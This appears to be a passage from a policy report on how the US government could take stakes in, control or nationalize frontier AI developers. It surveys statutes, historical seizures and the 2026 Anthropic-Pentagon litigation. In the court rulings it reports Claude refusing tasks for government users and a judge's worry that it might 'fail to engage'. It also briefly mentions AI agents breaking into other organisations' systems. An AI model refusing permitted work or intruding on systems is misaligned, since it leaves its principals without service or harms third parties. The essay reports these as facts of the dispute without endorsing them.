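The US government has already become a shareholder in strategic companies without a bill like Sanders's. In August 2025 it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The money came from grants the government had awarded but not yet paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* adds that Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat, governance rights or information rights.

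The deal has been a financial success so far. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and Trump later said he should have asked for more. But the government may not have needed shares to influence Intel, because the president already had considerable power over the company. Days before the deal, Trump had publicly called for the chief executive to resign. He then suggested that Intel give the government 10%, and by his account the chief executive agreed.

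By June 2026 officials were talking to AI developers about similar stakes. Trump described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics. Altman had been discussing the idea with the administration for more than a year. Anthropic had not, according to the source quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). But Anthropic isn't opposed in principle. The findings in Sanders's bill quote its suggestion of a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute the money.

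Trump's interest in a stake in Nvidia is more recent. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reported in August 2025 that Bessent, the treasury secretary, had ruled one out, saying Nvidia didn't need financial support. On 24 November 2026 Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about taking a stake and that it was "probably not too late". A week later Semafor, citing unnamed White House officials, reported that he was serious but had not raised the idea with the company. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* relayed the report. The White House responded by pointing to an interview in which Trump said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

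The government would find it much harder to take a stake in Nvidia than in Intel, because it owes Nvidia no unpaid grants that it could convert into shares. A 10% stake would cost about $500 billion at Nvidia's June value, while by February the government had committed about $10 billion to all its stakes combined. A stake would also give the government little control over AI models, since Nvidia makes the chips and other companies decide what to train on them.

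Other countries have different ways of getting shares. Kalash notes that India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for public computing power and other support. Gulf states buy shares, as they have at OpenAI and xAI. The US government is still discussing whether to accept shares as a gift.

### The owner who writes the rules

DeHaven compares a government that owns part of a company it regulates to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. The government might favour that company when it awards contracts, or go easy on it when it breaks the law.

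The conflict grows with the public's stake. Suppose regulators blocking a model would reduce Anthropic's value by 10%, or $150 billion. The public would lose $7.5 billion if it owned 5% of the company and $75 billion if it owned 50%. In the second case, everybody's annual payment would fall, and voters might punish the regulators for being careful.

The government can face this conflict without owning shares, as it does with Nvidia. It decides whether Nvidia may sell advanced chips to China, and since January 2026 its licensing rules have directed part of the proceeds from some of those sales to the Treasury, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. So the government earns money when it approves exports that it restricts for national security reasons. Owning 10% of Nvidia would give it another reason to approve them. Trump himself holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares,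 although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

Kalash hopes to limit such conflicts with his separate fund and its restricted votes. The fund would either avoid board seats or give them to independent people with a purely financial role, and the companies would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules. Competitors could still bid for government contracts. He also wants companies that receive public support to give something other than shares in return, such as cheap computing power for universities and startups.

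Separating the managers would probably stop an official from approving a model to benefit her own department's investments, but it wouldn't stop Congress from noticing that a safety law had made voters' dividends smaller. Alaska's politicians have been fighting about the size of its dividend for years. Keeping the stake small would help more, but a small stake would pay people very little.

Kalash's fund also can't do what Sanders wants, because taking away the public's votes reduces its control by as much as it reduces the danger that officials will misuse those votes. The fund suits someone who mainly cares about profits, but a law that applies to every developer, including those the government doesn't own, would do more for someone concerned about dangerous releases.

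### Running the service

Some people think the problem is that AI companies are businesses at all. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning both companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They argue that frontier models are very expensive to train, lose most of their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. A company might therefore be very useful to the public and still be a bad investment.

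One proposal would split each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices. The agencies could refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and limit the number of expensive training runs. They would aim to make AI useful instead of trying to replace people with AGI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

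This is the best case for public operation, because it explains what a public developer would do differently. Even Altman has said that it "might be better" if the government built AGI, though he doesn't think that is likely on the current path. But the foreign laboratories are weak precedents, because they operate alongside private companies and none took over a frontier developer.

The cost would be enormous. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress oversees a research portfolio of about $200 billion. Anthropic's commitments to its computing partners are more than four times that, although spread over several years. Public agencies could spend less if they stopped trying to stay at the frontier, which Schneier and Sanders would welcome but a government worried about China would not. Schneier and Sanders would also pay researchers civil-service salaries and let anyone who objected leave.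 Many researchers might stay if the whole industry had collapsed, but if Google was still hiring, the government could get Anthropic's offices without its researchers. The plan depends on investors abandoning Anthropic, and so far they have done the opposite.

The plan also comes close to being a bailout. Schneier and Sanders don't want to reward executives or investors, but someone would have to pay the companies' bills. Senator Sanders's bill forbids his fund from rescuing an insolvent company, and Kalash would rule out automatic rescues. Neither rule could stop a future Congress from finding the money elsewhere. Gary Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Quartz that governments that have put money into a company tend to give it more. If every household received a payment from AI companies, letting one of those companies fail would be even harder.

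David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser, fears a "central government AI". Like Thierer's worry about speech, this fear is most reasonable if the government runs the service and has absorbed all its competitors, because people would then have nowhere else to go. Public ownership of a few non-voting shares doesn't create this danger, and a public service that competes with private ones creates much less of it.

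Ackerman thinks leaving AI with its current owners is more dangerous. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. If the people building a technology believe this, it is hard to see why they should decide whether to continue.

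Ackerman's argument supports taking the decision to continue away from the companies, but it doesn't follow that the government should make that decision and continue instead. A ban or a strict licensing law could also take the decision away from them. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, and nationalization would finish that process by giving their models to the government that runs it. He opposes paying the owners anything and says the government can use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies, although the Act is mainly a way to make companies fill the government's orders, not to take their shares.

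## Legal routes to a takeover, their past use and their cost

Ackerman's plan to seize AI companies under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would have been more plausible in 1950. The original Act let the government requisition private property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining provisions mostly let the president give companies orders. To own or run a frontier developer, an administration would need a different law, and the laws that past administrations used either no longer exist or cover industries very unlike AI.

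### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Act's mildest power is to demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

Title I of the Act is much stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the power to jump the queue from two broader powers:

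- Priority: a company must fill the government's orders before anyone else's. The Pentagon uses this power regularly. A developer that was short of compute would have to run the military's requests first.
- Compelled contracts: the president can make a company accept an order it doesn't want.
- Allocation: the president can decide how companies distribute "materials, services, and facilities", and on what conditions. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. It has barely used allocation since, though during the pandemic it redirected vaccines and test kits.

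Under an aggressive reading of the Act's allocation power, the government could gain considerable control over a developer, for example by reserving half of its compute for military work. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's scarcity test, which requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without badly disrupting civilian supplies. The chips that run a model are scarce, but the model isn't, because a developer can copy it at almost no cost. But the statute's wording ties this test to controlling a material's general distribution, so an order to a single company might not have to meet it.

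None of these powers lets officials take a company's shares or dismiss its chief executive. The government has used another part of the Act, which funds loans and purchases, to make equity investments, but those require a willing seller.

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force.

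Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the next deadline to 11 December 2026. It is part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. During a lapse, agencies can't award new contracts with priority ratings, though they can arguably place new orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that never expire, including one that lets the government review foreign investment. If a company could drag out a dispute until the Act lapsed, the government might therefore temporarily lose the power to give it new orders, though it could still block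 the company's foreign investors.

### Could the Act force a company to retrain a model?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to override Anthropic's limits on military use, then apparently dropped this within days in favour of designating the company a supply-chain risk, as Lawfare reported. So no court had to decide whether the threat was lawful. Rozenshtein thinks its legality depends on what the government demands.

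If the government wanted the same model without the company's terms of use, it would argue that this is an existing product under a different contract, because the weights don't change. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally refuse a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also rely on allocation, which allows it to attach conditions. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government.

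If the government wants the company to retrain the model and remove its safeguards, the company has a much better case, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies have claimed that the Act lets them order products a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant this. By default, the regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The Supreme Court has also become suspicious of officials who claim enormous powers under vague laws, which is partly why it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

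The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Judges might still hesitate. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, although the FBI was relying on a much weaker law than the Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if choices about training count as editorial choices, which the courts haven't settled.

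An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* says the government has never used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. A court order would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would struggle to tell whether researchers who opposed the project had retrained a model badly on purpose. So the Act can probably get the military priority access to a developer's current model, perhaps on the military's own terms, but it is a poor way to get a different model.

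### Secrecy, exports and emergencies

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publishing it would harm national security. The government can renew the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 the National Security Agency had the office impose secrecy orders on a voice scrambler and a cipher device. The inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

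This law applies to patent applications. Frontier developers can keep their best methods as trade secrets and have no need to patent a model's weights, so often there would be no application to suppress. A secrecy order also stops an inventor from publishing something without handing it to the government. (A different law lets the government use any patented invention without permission if it pays for it, which is no help with trade secrets either.)

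Export controls apply more widely, because they cover technology that nobody has tried to patent. The Commerce Department can forbid a company from sending a technology abroad or sharing it with foreign citizens inside the United States. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, federal prosecutors investigated him for three years for exporting a munition without a licence. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled in a different case that the source code of encryption software was protected speech, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its rules on exporting encryption.

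PGP was already on computers around the world by then. A frontier model usually sits on servers that its developer controls, so export controls work much better on it, as they did on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. These controls only let the government forbid things, though. The Commerce Department can keep a model from foreign customers, but it can't order the company to train another one or give the Pentagon a copy. The threat of a restriction may still persuade a company to do either voluntarily. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no published rule defines when a developer has failed to cooperate.

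The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. President Trump used it in 2020 to try to ban TikTok. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because the law protects the exchange of "informational materials", and President Biden later withdrew the ban. The Act would let a president freeze the shares that Abu Dhabi's MGX holds in OpenAI, but not take OpenAI from its American owners. Lawyers could also argue for years about whether model weights count as informational materials.

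### Taking possession

President Truman tried to go further without asking Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government left each company's president in charge as operating manager. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills. The companies got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

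The DPA still contained its requisition power at the time, but the administration considered the procedure too slow. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to give presidents a general power to seize factories during strikes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Courts still use his test. If a president seized an AI company by decree, its shareholders would quickly cite *Youngstown* to challenge the seizure.

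A developer that challenged a takeover in court might win too late. Truman could do little to the steel mills in eight weeks that a court couldn't reverse, but officials could copy a developer's model weights on the first day. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but would find it very hard to check that they had.

Some old statutes might also get a president around *Youngstown*. A 1948 law lets the president take possession of a factory if its owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", and a developer would argue that a model is neither. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to take control of wire communications during war or a threat of war, and a lawyer might stretch this to include data centres. Nobody has tested either law on anything like an AI company.

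The federal takeover of the railways is an example of a seizure that Congress had approved. A 1916 law let the president take over transport in wartime, and President Wilson used it in December 1917, when freight was piling up on the way to Atlantic ports. Shareholders kept their shares, and the government paid the companies an annual rent based on their average operating income over the previous three years. Most of the people who had run the trains continued to run them.

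The government combined competing railway lines into one system and moved the freight, but it raised wages faster than fares and lost more than $1 billion. Railway unions wanted government control to be permanent, but Congress returned the railways to the companies in March 1920. The wartime takeover power still exists, but it covers only transport.

### Conservatorship

A government can also take over a company's management without taking possession of its property. In July 2008 Congress created a regulator that could put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that finance American mortgages, into conservatorship. A conservator takes over the powers of a company's directors and shareholders. The regulator put both companies into conservatorship five weeks later, with the consent of their boards. The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses in return for preferred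 shares and the right to buy 79.9% of their common stock for almost nothing.

Ordinary shareholders kept their stock, but Fannie Mae's shares lost about 90% of their value the next trading day. The companies drew roughly $190 billion from the Treasury and later paid it about $300 billion. The government had described the conservatorship as temporary, but it was still in place more than 16 years later. Shareholders sued for compensation, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022, partly because owners of such heavily regulated companies had never had a right to keep the government out.

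The 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the most tempting precedent for a government that wants to control an AI company cheaply. No conservatorship law covers AI developers, but if Congress passed one well before a crisis, people who bought shares afterwards would have a weaker claim to compensation. The 2008 takeover also depended on the companies' weakness. Both were close to failing, and their boards consented because they needed the government's money. Anthropic has just raised more than $107 billion and would fight a takeover.

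### A state monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than any of these. A new civilian commission took over the wartime bomb programme and owned all the country's fissile material and nearly every plant that produced it. Private companies couldn't build reactors for themselves or patent atomic weapons. Information about nuclear weapons and materials was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person didn't work for the government.

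The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. By 1954 the government wanted civilian nuclear power, partly because the Soviet Union and Britain were developing it, and Congress let companies own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel until 1964 and leased it to the companies. It still owns the weapons plants and laboratories, though contractors operate most of them.

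Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but this time it would have to pay private owners. The secrecy rule might be easier to copy than government ownership, because Congress could declare certain AI research secret wherever it happened without buying anything. However, a law that covered researchers' own ideas would face serious First Amendment challenges.

Congress could in principle authorise any of these measures with a new act, and it can move quickly. Before the September 2001 attacks, private contractors screened passengers at American airports. Ten weeks later, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, which hired more than 40,000 screeners within a year. Some politicians had opposed making screeners federal employees, but hardly anyone wanted to defend the existing system. Until something equally frightening happens with AI, a takeover law would need the support of both the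 new Democratic Congress and President Trump.

### What the owners would get

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that this requirement mainly affects the price and hardly restricts what the government may take, which includes patents and corporate shares as well as land.

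Courts usually set compensation for a taking at what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on that day. This measures the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If officials believed that Anthropic's next model would win a war, their belief would raise the price only if investors shared it.

At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Taking the whole company would probably cost something between the two, because people with options have to pay something for their shares. The administration has asked Congress for $1.1 trillion of ordinary defence spending in the 2027 financial year and another $350 billion through a separate bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National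 Security Outlook* (2026). Buying Anthropic would therefore cost between 90% and 124% of the total defence request. If OpenAI cost $1.25 trillion, the valuation it was reportedly targeting in its latest funding round, buying both companies would cost about twice that request. To get Google DeepMind, the government would have to negotiate with Alphabet or take over all of Alphabet.

A government could borrow the money, and unlike most defence spending, this would buy a business with an income. But at 4% interest, the debt for Anthropic alone would cost $52 billion to $72 billion a year, while the company reported an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. Its revenue was growing extremely fast, but the customers behind that growth could leave after a takeover.

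The cost would depend heavily on the date of the taking. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the morning of its debut, so a court that chose a price from a few hours earlier could cost taxpayers an extra $200 billion. Shareholders would probably also demand the premium that buyers normally pay for a whole company. A 20% premium would add between $260 billion and $360 billion.

### If the threat changes the price

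Once investors suspect a seizure, the share price will start to reflect it. Courts generally try to ignore this effect when they set compensation. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion and rumours of a takeover reduced that to $1 trillion, the government should still have to pay $1.5 trillion. Otherwise it could make property cheaper by threatening to take it. The Supreme Court endorsed this principle in a 1961 case about land.

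The same principle can work against the owners. In 1942 the government requisitioned a tugboat whose price had risen because the armed forces were buying so many boats. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner wasn't entitled to the part of the value that the government's own wartime demand had created. If a war broke out and Anthropic's shares doubled because investors expected the Pentagon to need Claude, the government would argue that it owed nothing for the increase.

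Compensation is harder to settle when regulation has lowered a company's value before a takeover. The government doesn't usually have to compensate a company for rules that make it less profitable. Suppose it banned exports of Anthropic's best model, the company lost $300 billion of its value, and a year later the government took it over. The shareholders would probably have to bear that loss if the ban was a genuine security measure, but they should get the money back if it was the first step in the takeover. They would have to prove that it was, probably using classified documents that the government wouldn't want to release. This gives a government that is considering a takeover a bad incentive to regulate the company first so that it can buy it at a lower price.

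### Taking less than the whole company

Porcaro argues that the government could get control of Anthropic for much less than its market value. In a company with one kind of share, it would need to buy only 51% of the shares. At Anthropic, it could take just the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T shares, which control the company but have no claim on its profits.

Porcaro expects the government would have to pay something for control of Anthropic, but he thinks the price could be far below $1.4 trillion, the valuation the company was aiming for when he wrote. If a court valued control at, say, 5% of the company, the government would pay between $65 billion and $90 billion. Other companies have a milder version of the same weakness. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has 61% of the votes, and a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI appoints OpenAI's whole board.

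The remaining shareholders would sue, but Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that doesn't have to maximise profits, and it warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. If the government ran the business much as before, the shareholders would struggle to show that they had lost their property.

This approach is ingenious, but a judge might not accept it. Investors agreed to let a trust with a particular mission choose most of the directors, which isn't the same as agreeing to let the Pentagon do it. Company charters also often say that special shares lose their extra votes when they change hands, and a court would have to decide whether such a clause applied to a seizure. Porcaro himself calls the approach novel and expects courts to be sceptical. The less the government paid for the two classes of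 shares, the more the move would look like a disguised takeover of a trillion-dollar company.

If the government wanted only the current model, it could take a copy of the weights without taking over the company. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would have to pay for the copy. Because the developer would keep its own copy and its customers, the compensation might resemble a large licence fee. This looks like the best bargain in an emergency, though the copy would soon be out of date.

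### What the law can't deliver

A court can quickly transfer a company's shares to the government, but it can't make the researchers work there. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Congress could conscript researchers, as it conscripted doctors during the Korean War. However, the doctors already had the skills they needed, whereas researchers would have to invent something new and could easily be unproductive. The government would do better to offer them money and interesting work, which it could also do without a takeover.

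If the US government controlled an American parent company, it could obtain model weights stored abroad by telling the company's foreign subsidiaries to send them back. But the host country might object. Courts generally don't enforce a foreign government's seizure of property located in their own country, and Bostrom notes that a host government could, as a last resort, seize the data centres itself. The United States would still have its own copy of the model but no longer the only one, which might matter more if the purpose of the takeover was to keep the model from spreading.

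Foreign shareholders have the same constitutional right to compensation as Americans, at least if their countries are friendly. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips that AI companies need, bought Anthropic shares in the private placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The US government could legally take those shares if it paid TSMC for them, but after taking over an AI company, it would be very anxious to stay on good terms with its chip supplier.

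Shareholders from an enemy country would do much worse. In 1942 the United States seized General Aniline & Film, a large chemical company in New York, because it believed Germany's IG Farben secretly owned the company. The government ran it for more than 20 years while a Swiss firm claimed to be the real owner, then sold it to the public in 1965.

### What the precedents have in common

The main American cases differ in who understood the business, who had paid for it and whether it had civilian customers.

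| Case | Who had the know-how | Who had paid to build it | Civilian market | What the government took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–20 | Private managers and workers, who mostly stayed | Private investors | Very large | Possession for 26 months, in return for rent |
| Atomic energy, 1946–54 | Government laboratories and their contractors | Taxpayers | Almost none | Ownership of the industry |
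| Steel mills, 1952 | Private managers, who stayed | Private investors | Very large | Possession for eight weeks, until the Supreme Court ended it |
| Airport screening, 2001 | Private contractors, but new staff could learn the job in weeks | Airlines | Large | The work itself, permanently at most airports |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Company staff, most of whom stayed | Private investors, helped by an implied government guarantee | Very large | Control and a claim on most of the shares, for more than 16 years |

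When private companies had the expertise and the customers, the government took control, kept most of the existing staff and left the owners with their shares. It kept permanent ownership only of the atomic industry, where taxpayers had paid for everything and there was no civilian business to disrupt, and it let companies enter once a civilian market seemed possible. Airport screening is a partial exception, but the government could easily replace the screeners. Congress had passed a law before every takeover that lasted.

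Frontier AI currently resembles the railways more than the atomic bomb. Private companies have the know-how, investors paid for it, and the technology has a large civilian market. If the pattern holds, an American takeover would probably mean temporary government control that left shareholders in place, and a permanent state monopoly would be unlikely.

Five cases are weak evidence, though. All of them are American and famous, and they leave out the many times when officials considered a takeover and decided against it. More American seizures wouldn't change the pattern much, since the government took over dozens of plants during the Second World War, usually because of strikes, and gave them back. Including other countries would change it more. After 1945, for example, Britain nationalized its coal mines, railways and most of its steel industry, all of which had private owners and millions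 of customers, and compensated the shareholders mainly with government bonds. It could do this because a party that wanted public ownership had won a large majority in Parliament. The American pattern may therefore reflect American politics more than the nature of the industries.

AI could also become more like the atomic case. If models begin to design their successors, more of the know-how will be in files that the government can copy. If training becomes too expensive for investors, taxpayers may have to pay for it. And if a model becomes so dangerous that nobody is allowed to sell it, there will be no civilian market to lose.

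## How the US government has used its power over developers

The railway, steel and mortgage takeovers happened in industries that officials already understood. In 2026 the US government had its first serious conflicts with AI developers, which are more direct evidence of what it will do. It fought with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. It restricted a model that some officials considered unsafe, forcing Anthropic to withdraw it. It also learned that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

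If the government is going to take over the developers, alarms like these should push them towards a merger, or at least government direction. If it is going to control them without owning them, each conflict should leave officials with more power over training and release.

### Two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the arrangement developed, and most of its account is undisputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, and looser rules than other customers. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis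 and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing laws don't address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't rule them out. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

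The Pentagon had a reasonable case too. Elected governments are supposed to decide how to fight, and a company that sells rifles to the army doesn't choose its targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic had told him in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A general would understandably dislike having to do that. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

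### Two threats in one meeting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the Pentagon and essential to it.

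Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban might have destroyed the company, because Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power, and all three sell cloud services to the military.

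The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

The government threatened to compel Anthropic and then chose to leave it. It could do so because Hegseth had other suppliers who, he said, had never raised such concerns. A government with only one possible supplier would have had a much stronger reason to use force. A small test of this came in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The government badly wanted the model, but officials negotiated for it instead of using force. Within two weeks, White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

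### The ruling in California

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company because it criticised them. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before that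 week, although its contracts had always included the same two restrictions.

Michael had also misunderstood the technology when he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic can't reach a model after the military has installed it. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government's lawyers dropped Michael's argument and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could try that, and that nobody had given a reason to think Anthropic would. Officials could have learned all this by asking Anthropic, and Lin ruled that they had denied it due process by not giving it a chance to respond first.

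The designation also broke the law that Hegseth cited. Congress passed it in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read this as covering hidden attacks, not open arguments about a contract. The Pentagon had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

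Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. It relied on the *Youngstown* steel case, but Lin held that it hadn't shown he lacked that authority. This could matter later, because a president who quietly told agencies to stop buying from a developer, and gave no sign that he was punishing it, would probably face much less legal risk.

### The ruling in Washington

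The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under this law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, two of the three, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. On 25 September those two outvoted the third and upheld the designation.

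The decision depended heavily on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on his reading, the test is the effect on the product, regardless of the supplier's motives.

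Katsas also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry about how Claude would behave. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that he cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed an overseas operation. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". He rejected the free-speech claim because he believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He also found no due process violation, since the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them.

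Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and hadn't been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
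|---|---|---|
| Law | Pentagon procurement law of 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion of a system | Any manipulation of a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
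| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work lawful |

Congress wrote the 2018 law more broadly, so the two courts could both be right about the statutes. The courts disagree more directly about motive, and each has a point. Hegseth had been demanding "any lawful use" from every AI supplier since early January, so the Pentagon might well have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to the press. But the contract dispute can't explain a ban on every military contractor doing any business with Anthropic.

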